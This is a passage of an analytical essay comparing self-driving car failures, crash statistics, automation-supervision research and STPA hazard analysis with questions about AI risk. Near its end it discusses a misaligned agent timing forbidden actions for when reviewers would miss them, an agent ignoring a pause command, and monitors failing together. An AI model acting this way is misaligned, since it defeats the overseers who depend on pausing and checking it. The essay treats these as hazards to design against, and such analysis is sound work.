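The car had most of the information it needed. It had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute before the impact. Its planning software checked whether her path or the Nissan's would cross the car's path, but not whether their paths would cross each other. After the Nissan hit her, the software had no representation of an injured person who must still be nearby.

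The second movement had more ordinary causes. Just before the impact, the laser sensors used to locate objects detected only her raised leg, so the software calculated that she was beside the car. It therefore treated the impact as a side collision, which triggered a manoeuvre to get out of traffic instead of the emergency stop that a frontal collision would have triggered. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but a map error kept the software from recognising this. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already dragging her.

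Cummings writes that the car predicted the collision at least seven seconds ahead and sped up anyway. The timeline shows that the car sped up, but not that it predicted the collision that early. Seven to eight seconds before the collision, the car predicted that the pedestrian would cross its lane, which she did safely. Its collision checker first predicted an impact 0.41 seconds beforehand.

Cummings also writes that the car "forgot" the pedestrian because computer vision has no memory. The car did have a kind of memory, since it had followed her for 38 seconds, but it lost track of her once the Nissan had thrown her into the air. Exponent concluded that the failure to identify her as a person didn't contribute to the dragging, because after a collision the software treats anything that is not a vehicle as a possible person. The software's error was in estimating her position.

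Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, but would not have driven on afterwards. It also calculated that the car could have avoided her by braking as soon as she landed in its lane. No person reacts that fast, but Koopman points out that the industry promises superhuman reactions. He also argues that a car should not move by itself after hitting something that might be a person.

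As with the Mars Polar Lander, investigators found no broken component or software fault, and a feature meant to reduce danger made the injuries worse. Cruise then made its own position worse by not pointing out the dragging when it met regulators the next day, though more than 100 employees already knew about it. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, and the company recalled 950 cars. Its recall notice to NHTSA described a defect in the subsystem that chooses how a car responds to a collision. This fits the critics' view that danger comes from poor design, management and oversight. It is weaker evidence about what neural networks can't do, because much of the failure came from a map label and a rule for pulling over.

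### Waymo against human drivers

Investigators can explain how a car failed, but estimating how often such cars fail requires mileage data. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, is the only operator that publishes enough of it. In the most useful independent comparison, Teoh and colleagues compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas, leaving out freeways. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each Waymo crash to the police, and they counted the doubtful cases.

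Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, where most of the crashes Cummings discusses took place. In Austin it was 3% higher, though that figure is based on just two Waymo crashes.

Waymo's own, more recent figures run to June 2026. By then, its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. The company compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of average human drivers on surface streets, excluding freeways. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The 95% reduction means about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

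A company's analysis of its own safety record deserves some suspicion, and the independent evidence is much less clear for cyclists. Waymo reported that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injured cyclists than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. Teoh and colleagues counted all police-reportable crashes with cyclists, injured or not, and found three, a rate slightly above that of human drivers. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times as high. But they found an 81% reduction in injuries overall, almost the same as Waymo's.

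Cummings disputes that Waymo is safer than human drivers, partly because of which drivers it is compared with. She told Land Line that average drivers have 224 non-fatal crashes per 100 million miles, drivers for services such as Uber have nearly 1,400, Waymo has about 1,000, Cruise 3,000 and Zoox 4,000. She concluded that Waymo is at best as safe as ride-hail drivers, whom she considers four to six times more dangerous than the average driver. She accepted that the differences were not statistically significant.

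Cummings's crash rate for Waymo is almost eight times the IIHS rate, mostly because the two define a crash differently. Until June 2025, companies had to report any physical contact, however slight. Teoh and colleagues judged that people would have reported only about 17% of the driverless Waymo crashes in their sample to the police. Applying that share to Cummings's figure of 1,000 gives about 170. If her figure of 224 for average drivers counts only crashes reported to the police, as national statistics usually do, then Waymo does better than the average driver even on her data.

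She is right that the choice of comparison drivers can change the result. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crash rates in San Francisco and found 14.1 per million miles for Waymo's driverless pilot. The rate for human drivers was 15.5 at Uber, but 36.2 and 50.5 in two ride-hail datasets from Cruise. Waymo's rate could therefore look 9% or 72% lower than that of human drivers. Cruise's driverless cars had the highest rate, at about 60.

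The average driver in the IIHS study is easy to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes occurred on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, which suggests that Waymo's cars drove more on slow streets. About half of the Waymos that crashed were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Teoh and colleagues say that a lower crash rate than people's doesn't make a car safe. Counting crashes regardless of fault, however, makes Waymo look worse. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* reviewed 45 of the worst crashes and attributed most to human error. The one that was most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off.

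Cummings's second objection is that no company operates a true self-driving car, since all of them rely on remote staff, and that claims of AI driving better than people are therefore false. The crash data can't settle how much the staff contribute, because NHTSA's records don't separate employees who advise a car from those who steer it. The crash rates can still be accurate, but they measure software and people working together, so Waymo's record doesn't prove what AI can do alone. Still, remote staff can rarely help in the last second before a collision, so the software is probably the main reason Waymo's cars avoid crashes.

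### How many miles are enough?

Her third objection is that the cars have driven too few miles. Whether that is true depends on the kind of crash. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that researchers need more miles to measure rare, severe crashes than common, minor ones, and fewer miles to detect a large difference than a small one. Waymo has driven far enough to compare injuries, but deaths are much rarer, so comparing them takes more miles.

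Suppose human drivers have r fatal events per mile and a self-driving car is exactly as dangerous. If such events are independent, the chance that it drives m miles without one is:

P = exp(−r × m)

To be 95% confident that the car is safer, researchers need this chance to be no more than 5%. Solving for m gives:

m = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

In 2024 the United States had about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 250 million miles, which matches Cummings's figure. If the rate fell to 1.1, the distance would rise to about 273 million miles, because it takes more driving to show that a car beats safer drivers. A higher confidence level also requires more driving. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) cites an older estimate of 300 million miles for 99% confidence, based on one fatal crash every 65 million miles.

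Even 250 million miles of driving may not be enough to show that a self-driving car is safer than human drivers. A car that was half as deadly as human drivers would still cause an average of 1.5 deaths over that distance, and would have only a 22% chance of causing none.

The local rate of fatal crashes is a better comparison for a city taxi than the national rate. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, the distance needed is only about 136 million miles. Waymo had no fatal crash in the 50 million miles of the study, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a 33% chance of the same result. Cummings was therefore right that those miles were too few to draw a conclusion about deaths.

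Waymo's 271 million miles exceed both distances, but the formula applies only if there have been no fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, killing one person. Counting one fatal crash, whoever caused it, raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7. The required distance then becomes roughly 215 million miles at the city rate and 395 million at the national rate. A second fatal crash would raise even the city figure to 286 million, more than Waymo has driven. The comparison on deaths is therefore still close enough that the result depends on the benchmark, although the large fall in serious injuries makes it likely that Waymo also has a lower death rate.

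### From steering to sentences

Cummings wrote in IEEE Spectrum that the AI in cars is "based on the same principles as ChatGPT". She argued that both use statistics to guess what comes next, whether a word or a steering input, and that neither understands the situation it is in.

Self-driving cars and language models have important things in common. Engineers train both on examples instead of writing out every rule, so nobody can work out from the code what they will do. Both are less reliable in situations unlike their training data. In March 2023, for example, a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. Its model had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected correct laser measurements. A language model can make a similar mistake by giving the usual answer to a famous riddle after someone has changed a detail.

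Cruise's self-driving software was a chain of separate parts for perceiving objects, predicting their movements, planning a route and responding to collisions, whereas a language model is a single network that produces text. Some of Cruise's worst failures in October 2023 arose where one part passed information to the next. The comparison with Cruise works better for AI agents, because developers build them by connecting a language model to tools, permissions and rules, and those connections can fail too. Some car developers are also making their systems more like language models by training a single network to steer directly from video.

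The word "hallucination" also covers two different problems. A car that brakes for a shadow has misread its sensor data. A language model that cites a nonexistent court case has produced text that resembles a true answer, possibly without any information about the case. A second sensor may help the car, but the language model needs a way to look up the case or indicate that it lacks the information. The language model also usually has more time. A car must act within a fraction of a second and can't undo a collision, whereas a model writing a program can run it, find the error and try again.

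Calling both systems guessers also leaves out part of how developers train language models. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further by rewarding answers that people prefer or that solve a problem. The model still produces one piece of a word at a time, but that form of output puts no obvious limit on what it can work out.

If cars and language models rest on the same principles, as Cummings's analogy suggests, then Waymo's successes should be as informative about language models as Cruise's failures are, but she doesn't discuss this implication. In 2023 she wrote that neural networks struggle with even basic operations when the world doesn't match their training data, and that they lack judgment under uncertainty. City streets are full of uncertainty, yet Waymo's cars now injure far fewer people per mile than average drivers do. Either the cars have acquired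 some of that judgment, or they can drive well without it. In both cases, a lack of human-like judgment is a poor guide to what AI can do.

The analogy is strongest when applied to unforeseen failures. Self-driving cars have one task and usually operate in a limited area, and they still failed on the road in ways their developers hadn't foreseen. A general-purpose AI agent has many more tasks and settings, so its developers should expect more surprises.

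### Why crash rates can't measure a first catastrophe

Nobody can calculate the chance of an AI takeover from these data. A crash rate is informative because cars repeat a similar task over millions of miles, and future driving resembles past driving. Even then, Teoh and colleagues limit their results to Waymo's current technology and locations. Findings that may not apply to another robotaxi company can hardly provide a probability that a different kind of AI will do something no AI has done before.

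AI has not caused an existential catastrophe in the roughly four years since ChatGPT appeared, but this record is weak evidence about the risk. If every year carried the same independent risk, four years without a catastrophe would rule out, at 95% confidence, only an annual risk above about 53%. The record is therefore consistent with both Cummings's dismissal and Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade. It is even weaker evidence about extinction, because only survivors can look back at it.

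People have had billions of conversations with chatbots, so counting conversations instead of years would give a far lower limit. But a harmless conversation with a system that couldn't take over doesn't test one that could. Counting years has a similar problem, because each year brings more capable models with more access to other computers.

Engineers can sometimes estimate rare disasters from frequent small failures, but only if both have the same causes. A car that brakes for a shadow and an agent that resists being switched off fail for different reasons, so phantom-braking reports, however numerous, can't be used to estimate the probability of an AI takeover or to rule one out. Leveson distrusts such probabilities even for more familiar systems. More relevant evidence would come from testing whether AI agents do the things a takeover would require, such as hiding their actions or getting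 around their operators' limits.

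## Is human error the main danger when people supervise AI?

Human-factors researchers accept that people who supervise AI make mistakes, but they trace many of those mistakes to the job that designers gave them. Most plans for using AI safely put a person in charge of it, such as a driver behind the wheel or an officer who approves each target, so that person is the obvious one to blame when something goes wrong.

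### The 94% statistic

Cummings argues in her IEEE Spectrum essay that supporters of self-driving cars often misread an NHTSA figure as showing that human drivers cause 94% of crashes. NHTSA's investigators assigned each crash a single "critical reason", usually the last failure before impact, and the agency warned that this was "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash". Under that method, if someone brakes too late on a badly lit bend, only the driver's error is recorded as the critical reason, even if the lighting contributed. Removing the driver would not necessarily prevent the crash, because the bend would still be dark and the software might fail there too.

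Cummings argues that automation moves human error from the end of the chain of events to the beginning, when people write the software. In June 2022 a Cruise car began a left turn across the path of an oncoming Prius. Its software predicted that the Prius was about to turn, which was physically impossible at that speed, and stopped the car in the middle of the intersection. The Prius hit it, injuring people in both cars. Cummings considers such errors far harder to deal with than a driver's because they stay hidden until a particular situation triggers them.

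She is right that automation shifts human error from driving to programming, but it can also reduce that error, as Waymo's injury record suggests. A software fault can affect a whole fleet, while a drunk driver endangers only the people around one car. But a company can also correct the whole fleet at once, as Cruise did with its 950 cars, which is impossible with human drivers. "Coding" is also too narrow a word for faults that come from training data. Woods and Sarter's warning about "designer error" applies to "programmer error" too, if that term simply replaces "driver error".

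### Bainbridge's impossible task

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why capable people supervise machines badly. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from the cockpit. She observed that designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. Usually the rest is watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

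Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator adjusts a process with a few smooth actions, but one who has spent months only watching tends to overshoot, and then can't tell whether the strange readings come from a fault or from the correction. Operators usually take over because something is already wrong, which is when they need more skill than normal. They also need an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to respond quickly to an alarm doesn't have time for that. She also worried that the first generation of supervisors was relying on skills it had learned by doing the job manually, which later generations would never acquire.

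Bainbridge cited experiments by Norman Mackworth and concluded that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention on a display for only about half an hour when little is happening on it. An automatic alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

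Bainbridge's most fundamental objection applies even to an operator who never gets bored. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better and faster than a person, then asks a person to check those decisions. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task", she wrote. The operator can't follow the decisions in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgment wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to overrule them.

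"Impossible" is too strong as a description of attention alone. Mackworth's volunteers, who watched a clock hand for occasional double jumps, missed roughly 15% of them in the first half hour and a little over a quarter after that, so they still caught most. Whether that is good enough depends on how serious a miss would be.

Bainbridge's remedies have drawbacks. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. Where people must check individual decisions, the computer should use methods and a speed they can follow, even if that is less efficient. Simulators can help maintain skills, but no one can simulate an unknown fault, so training has to teach general strategies. Operators of the systems that fail least often may therefore need the most training, which is hard to justify to a company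 that automated to save on labour.

### What changes when the machine is AI

Forty years later, Mica Endsley argued in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) that all of this still applies, and she added five problems specific to AI. Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, is best known for her work on situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening around you and what is likely to happen next. The last column of the table below shows what her argument implies for more capable systems.

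| Irony | Why it arises | As AI improves |
|---|---|---|
| AI is still not very intelligent | It copes badly with new situations and lacks a model of cause and effect | Fades |
| Smarter, more adaptive AI is harder to understand | Nobody wrote its rules, and its behaviour changes over time | Worsens |
| People compensate less for the faults of more capable AI | They don't realise when their own awareness is low | Worsens |
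| Smarter AI hides its limits and biases better | People start from its recommendation and look for support | Worsens |
| Natural language makes AI's reliability harder to judge | Fluent answers leave out cues such as the source and age of the information | Worsens |

Of Endsley's five ironies, the first has held up least well. She was describing the ChatGPT of early 2023, which she called an excellent mimic, and later models do much that she thought pattern recognition could not. Her other four points don't depend on AI being unintelligent, and they become more pressing if she is wrong about the first.

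Her second irony needs adjusting for language models. She describes AI that keeps learning while people use it, but most language models stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. Users may therefore face an abrupt change after they have learned the old version's weaknesses, rather than a gradual daily drift.

For the third, she cites a study of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported more complacency and 15% reported mind-wandering and driving while tired. Both could be true at different times, because a driver with less to do can look around more but may also stop looking. But people can't tell which state they are in. Endsley's review of 37 studies found very little correlation between how aware people thought they were and how aware they actually were.

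Pfaff, who directs a research department at the US Army War College, takes up a stronger version of the argument. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, cites the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues for the view that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because a system that often fails keeps people alert. Whether that is true depends on two rates. If the system makes an error in a fraction e of cases, and the reviewer catches a fraction c of those errors, the share of cases in which an error gets through is:

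e × (1 − c)

Suppose a system errs in 5% of cases and an alert reviewer catches 80% of the errors. Then 1% of cases go wrong. If an improved version errs in only 2% of cases, but the reviewer relaxes and catches just 20% of the errors, 1.6% of cases go wrong. If the new version errs in 1% of cases and the reviewer still catches only 20% of the errors, 0.8% of cases go wrong, fewer than with the original system. Zerilli's paradox is therefore possible but not inevitable. This calculation also treats all errors as equally serious. Endsley mentions the "lumberjack effect", the psychologist Christopher Wickens's term for automation that improves routine performance but can make the rare failures more catastrophic.

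### What the experiments measured

In Cummings's four-hour driving simulation, brain activity fell after about 20 minutes, which fits well with the half hour Mackworth reported. The simulation is less direct evidence about safety, because her Physics Today interview doesn't include whether participants drove worse after the drop. She also doesn't say how many people took part or how her group measured brain activity.

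That last omission matters because a brain signal can move either way as attention fades. *Advancements in Fatigue Detection* reports a study that kept people in a driving simulator for seven hours and used near-infrared light to track the oxygen in their brains' blood supply. Performance on an attention test fell over the session, while the oxygen signal rose. In seven of eight participants, a higher signal went with worse performance. The paper also cites an earlier two-hour driving test that put the limit for safe highway driving at 80 minutes, four times Cummings's figure. People do tire and lose attention at the wheel, but how long that takes depends on the task and the measure.

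None of this directly compares driving with supervising a machine that drives. A 2013 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Manzey and Li comes closer, because it pooled experiments with different degrees of automation. According to slides on the National Academies website, the more of the task the automation did, the less people knew about the situation, even though the automation was working well.

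Checking a language model is a different job from watching a dial, since the reviewer has to read and think about each answer. But *Ironies of Generative AI*, a review in the *International Journal of Human–Computer Interaction*, traces people's difficulties with generative AI to problems that human-factors researchers have observed in aviation and driving for over thirty years. Some studies find that generative AI makes people more productive, while many others find that people work ineffectively with it.

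According to Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, two experiments from early 2026 suggest that reviewers give up some of their own judgment. Researchers at the Wharton business school found that people using language models spent less and less time checking the results and relied on the AI's answer even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". Princeton researchers found that a popular chatbot's usual way of talking made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth, much as if they had seen only evidence for what they already believed.

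These findings support Endsley's fourth and fifth ironies, but Defense One doesn't report how large the effects were. The findings also concern how people judge answers, whereas someone supervising an AI agent must judge a long series of actions. If the agent asks permission a hundred times a day and the request is harmless every time, the supervisor is in much the same position as the people who watched Mackworth's clock for rare signals. Neither experiment measured how often trained reviewers with something at stake miss a serious mistake, which would be the most useful number for this kind of supervision.

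### One operator, many machines

Remote operators of self-driving cars already supervise AI. Cummings's research on them found that the division of tasks matters, because operators can have too little to do as well as too much. She told Physics Today about a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo's cars stopped and waited for remote operators to respond, and the city gridlocked. Her IEEE Spectrum essay describes a driver who got stuck among 20 Cruise cars that had lost contact with their operations center.

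A company that plans its staffing around average demand will be short of people when a shared problem strikes. Suppose one operator looks after 20 cars, and each needs a minute of help per hour. The operator is busy a third of the time and may well be bored. If the traffic lights go out and all 20 cars need help at once, the last one waits 19 minutes. The same would happen to someone supervising 20 copies of an AI agent, since copies of one model are likely to get stuck on the same thing.

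At least the stopped cars failed obviously, as Bainbridge recommended. That made them safer for their passengers, though they could still block an ambulance.

### The school in Minab

Poor supervision may have done far more harm in Iran, but the facts are disputed. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Press reports put the number of children killed at 120 or more.

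The US military used Maven, a Palantir system that combines data from many sources, to help choose targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said Maven identified priority targets and helped choose the weapons. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude model ran inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

Most accounts agree that the information was out of date. According to Futurism, the New York Times reported a preliminary finding that officers at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had built the target coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, adds that the US had once classified the building as a naval facility. An analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen, partly because the military's computer systems did not share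 information.

Accounts of the strike disagree about AI's role. Early on, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who rejected speculation that AI was to blame. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an internal Pentagon review who said that over-reliance on AI had contributed, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts. Erfan (2026) summarises that report in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, but the headline goes well beyond it, since the report listed AI as one cause among several and the Pentagon had announced nothing. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

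Members of Congress demanded in July that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation into the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). The Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November, after the elections (Newsweek, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). The claim of over-reliance therefore rests on what officials have told the press, and some of them may want software to take part of the blame.

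Maven could have contributed to the deaths even if Palantir's denial is true. Software that ranks the sites in a database can work exactly as specified and still recommend a school if the database lists the school as a naval facility. The software would then be reliable but not safe. This kind of mistake can also happen without AI. When American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the US government blamed outdated maps and databases.

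Even if a person made the final decision, as the retired general David Petraeus believes, that also settles little unless the person had the time and information to say no. A single team reviewing 1,000 targets one after another in 24 hours would have had 86 seconds for each, while twenty teams working in parallel would have had nearly half an hour per target. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, describes the degree of human oversight as unclear and says that people must still answer for the result.

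Some of the people who might have caught the error were no longer there. Central Command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, though it restored a few positions during the war. The cut was a management decision rather than a mistake by whoever approved the strike.

Investigators may also lack the records they need. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reported that the US military said it had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in a different deadly strike. Airliners carry recorders so that investigators can reconstruct what the crew and the automation each did. A military that doesn't keep equivalent records can't learn much from its accidents or convincingly clear its software or its officers.

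### Supervision and loss of control

Cases like Minab support the critics' view that AI already in use deserves more attention, and Minab can be explained without supposing that Maven had a goal of its own. But research on supervision also supports a premise of the argument for existential risk, that methods of control may not keep pace with AI's capabilities. Bainbridge's operator, who has to check a computer that makes better decisions than any person, is in much the same position as people trying to supervise a superintelligent AI. Four of Endsley's five ironies also imply that supervision gets harder as AI improves. Neither researcher applied her argument to human extinction, but critics who use their work to warn about today's systems have no obvious reason to disregard it when considering more powerful ones.

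This is only one premise. An inattentive supervisor does no harm while the machine does what people want, and the research on vigilance does not show that AI will pursue goals of its own. Supervision also doesn't have to depend on one tired person. Developers can limit what an agent may do without permission, and can use automatic monitors, including other AI systems. Bainbridge recommended alarms for the same reason, but her question about who notices when the alarm fails also applies to these monitors, since two similar models may overlook the same problem.

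Software is often easier to stop safely than an aircraft in flight. Bainbridge advised shutting a process down automatically wherever this is simple and cheap. A company can usually pause an agent that is writing code and lose only time, so it can stop the agent at the slightest doubt. Pausing an agent that runs part of a power grid can be dangerous, as it would be to switch off an aircraft in flight.

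A misaligned agent might also save its forbidden actions for the cases its reviewer would miss, a danger that the older research on automation didn't need to address. An autopilot doesn't choose to fail when the pilot is looking away, so a reviewer who catches 80% of its errors gives real protection. Results from ordinary automation could therefore overstate how well human supervision would work against a misaligned agent.

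For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a dependable automatic response, whatever it cost, instead of relying on people. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. Her example was a nuclear reactor. Applied to AI agents that could do irreversible damage faster than anyone could react, her rule would stop some projects. Cummings accepts something similar for generative AI in weapons, but in 2023 she called it irresponsible to ask for even a pause on AI in general.

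## Does Nancy Leveson's school reject existential risk or describe it differently?

Leveson does not appear to have said publicly whether she thinks AI could cause human extinction or take power from people. MIT's publication list for her research group has no title on either subject between early 2016 and January 2026. The closest is a 2023 paper by Ryan Bowers and John Thomas on an aircraft controlled by a neural network. The talks listed in MIT's *2025 STAMP Workshop Program / Schedule* (2025) range from cargo bicycles to recorded AI incidents, but none has a title about AI takeover.

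We can infer little from this about what Leveson believes, because her group works mainly on aircraft, weapons and hospitals. Other people have applied her methods to AI, but they don't speak for her and their conclusions differ. Some want to focus less on AI models and more on the systems around them, while others use her methods to work out how people could lose control of AI altogether.

### Her warning about nuclear weapons

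Leveson made her strongest statement about AI in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019), where she argued that systems controlling nuclear weapons require the most rigorous engineering practices. This rules out AI, which she called "unassurable", because no existing or foreseeable method could show that it deserved enough trust. She thought people mostly wanted it because it was fashionable and they expected miracles, and she feared that someone would try it anyway and cause a catastrophe.

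She counts nuclear war among the losses that safety engineers should prevent, so she clearly thinks AI could contribute to an enormous disaster. But the danger she describes comes from systems that act on false information, not from an AI with goals of its own, and she doesn't say whether nuclear war could end humanity. Her position is close to Cummings's on generative AI in weapons. She wrote the paper more than three years before ChatGPT appeared, but its argument has held up well because it depends on what engineers can demonstrate about AI, not on how capable AI is.

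Leveson and Thomas (2023) returned to the subject briefly in *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems*, where they asked how anyone could assure that a component built with AI meets its safety requirements and left the question to future research. They accepted total autonomy as a reasonable goal for many fairly simple systems, but predicted disaster if engineers take human ingenuity and adaptability out of complex ones. This is a serious warning about handing complex systems to AI agents, but it does not concern misalignment.

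### How STAMP explains an accident

STAMP treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which can be a person, a program or an organisation, uses control actions to keep a process within safety constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. It receives feedback about the effects of these actions. It chooses its actions using a process model, which represents how the process works and its current state. This model may be a pilot's mental picture or a few values stored in a program.

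Controllers usually form a hierarchy. A regulator constrains a company, the company constrains its operators, and the operators constrain a machine, while reports travel back up. Leveson also counts insurance, law and workplace culture as controls, so control doesn't require somebody to give orders.

Accidents often happen because a controller's process model doesn't match the real process. Her slides, Leveson, in *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, list four kinds of unsafe control action:

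- The controller doesn't give a command that safety requires.
- It gives an unsafe command.
- It gives a potentially safe command too early or too late.
- It stops a command too soon or applies it for too long.

STPA, the hazard analysis method built on STAMP, uses this list. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draw the control structure. They check each control action against the four kinds, then work out why a controller might act that way.

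Leveson's slides apply the model to an accident in Warsaw, where a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the runway in September 1993 and two people died. Pilots slow an airliner after landing partly with thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Deploying them in flight can be disastrous. In 1991 one had opened on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 over Thailand, and all 223 people on board died. The A320's software therefore blocked the reversers until its sensors indicated a landing. At Warsaw, events went as follows:

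1. The wheels skimmed over water on the runway. Because of this and other factors, the feedback indicated that the plane had not landed.
2. The software's process model therefore still had the plane in the air.
3. The pilots' process model was correct, because they knew they had landed.
4. They commanded reverse thrust.
5. The software ignored the command.
6. The plane ran off the end of the runway and into a small hill.

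The pilots gave the right command, and the software enforced a sensible rule against reverse thrust in flight, but that rule created a new hazard on the ground. A more reliable part would not have helped. Engineers could have changed the conditions the software used to detect a landing, or let the pilots override the rule, but an override would have brought back some of the danger the rule was meant to prevent.

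### The same steps for an AI agent

Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its files and tells it to free up storage by deleting duplicates. The losses to prevent include the permanent loss of records the company needs. One hazard is that the agent deletes a file that has no other copy.

The control structure has two loops. The agent controls the file server by sending delete commands and reading lists of files. An employee controls the agent by giving it instructions, reading its activity log and pausing it if necessary. Managers decide what permissions the agent and the employee have. The four kinds of unsafe control action apply to each loop.

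| Kind | Agent's command to delete | Employee's command to pause |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | It leaves a stray copy of the payroll where everyone can read it | The employee lets it go on deleting files that have no copy |
| Unsafe | It deletes the only copy of a contract | The employee pauses it halfway through a job, leaving a database unusable |
| Wrong time | It deletes a file before the backup has finished | The pause comes after the files have gone |
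| Wrong duration | It goes on deleting after it has freed enough space | The employee lifts the pause before finding the fault |

The last step is to explain how these things could happen. The agent might delete the only copy of a contract because its process model includes a backup that somebody erased that morning. The deletion would appear in the log as "duplicate removed", so the employee's process model would be wrong too. As at Warsaw, no component would have failed. The company could make the server keep deleted files for 30 days and check for a second copy before erasing anything.

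The agent might also carry on even if the employee does press pause. It might have misread the command as applying to a different job, or its training might have rewarded it for freeing space so strongly that it avoids interruptions. Leveson's method requires analysts to ask why a controller's safe command might not be followed, so both explanations belong in the analysis. One remedy for both is to have the pause command withdraw the agent's permissions on the server itself, so that the agent stops even if it doesn't follow the command. This works only if the agent can't restore those permissions.

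STPA has found flaws of this kind in real systems. In 2005 the US Missile Defense Agency used it to look for ways that its interceptors could launch by accident. Leveson gives examples using a fictional version of the system. In one, the software sends a command to enable firing, then identifies the target as friendly and sends a second command to cancel the first. The two commands travel on different channels. If the first is delayed, they arrive in the wrong order and the launcher stays ready to fire.

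Some evidence also suggests that STPA finds more problems than older methods do. In a 2022 comparison listed by MIT, separate teams applied STPA and an older method to the same industrial system without knowing about flaws that had already caused incidents there. Only the STPA team's recommendations would have prevented those incidents. In 2024, according to MIT's programme, specialists from aviation authorities and NASA used STPA on systems that had already passed certification and found conditions in which both engines could shut down without any component failing. Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, took part in both studies, so more independent tests would be useful. Neither study tested whether STPA can find the hazards of an AI that resists control.

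### What her criticism of probabilities means for extinction estimates

Leveson distrusts probabilistic risk assessment, the method of combining failure rates that engineers use to check an airliner against its one-in-a-billion target. The method depends on failures being independent and misses accidents in which nothing fails. She thinks it doesn't work for software, new technology or human error in complex systems. Two scientific evaluations she mentions, from the 1980s and 2002, both found that estimates of the same risk varied by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

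One wrong assumption can produce an error of that size. Suppose three automatic monitors watch an AI agent, and each misses a dangerous action with probability p. If they fail independently, all three miss it with probability p³. But suppose that in a fraction q of cases something defeats all three at once, perhaps because the developers built them from the same model. The probability that all three miss it is then:

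q + (1 − q) × p³

If p is one in 100 and the failures are independent, all three monitors miss one dangerous action in a million. If q is one in 1,000, they miss about one in 1,000, a thousand times as many.

Leveson's objections also apply to estimates of the risk of extinction from AI, including Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade. They apply because AI is new and consists of software, human decisions affect the outcome, and a disaster could happen even if every component met its specification.

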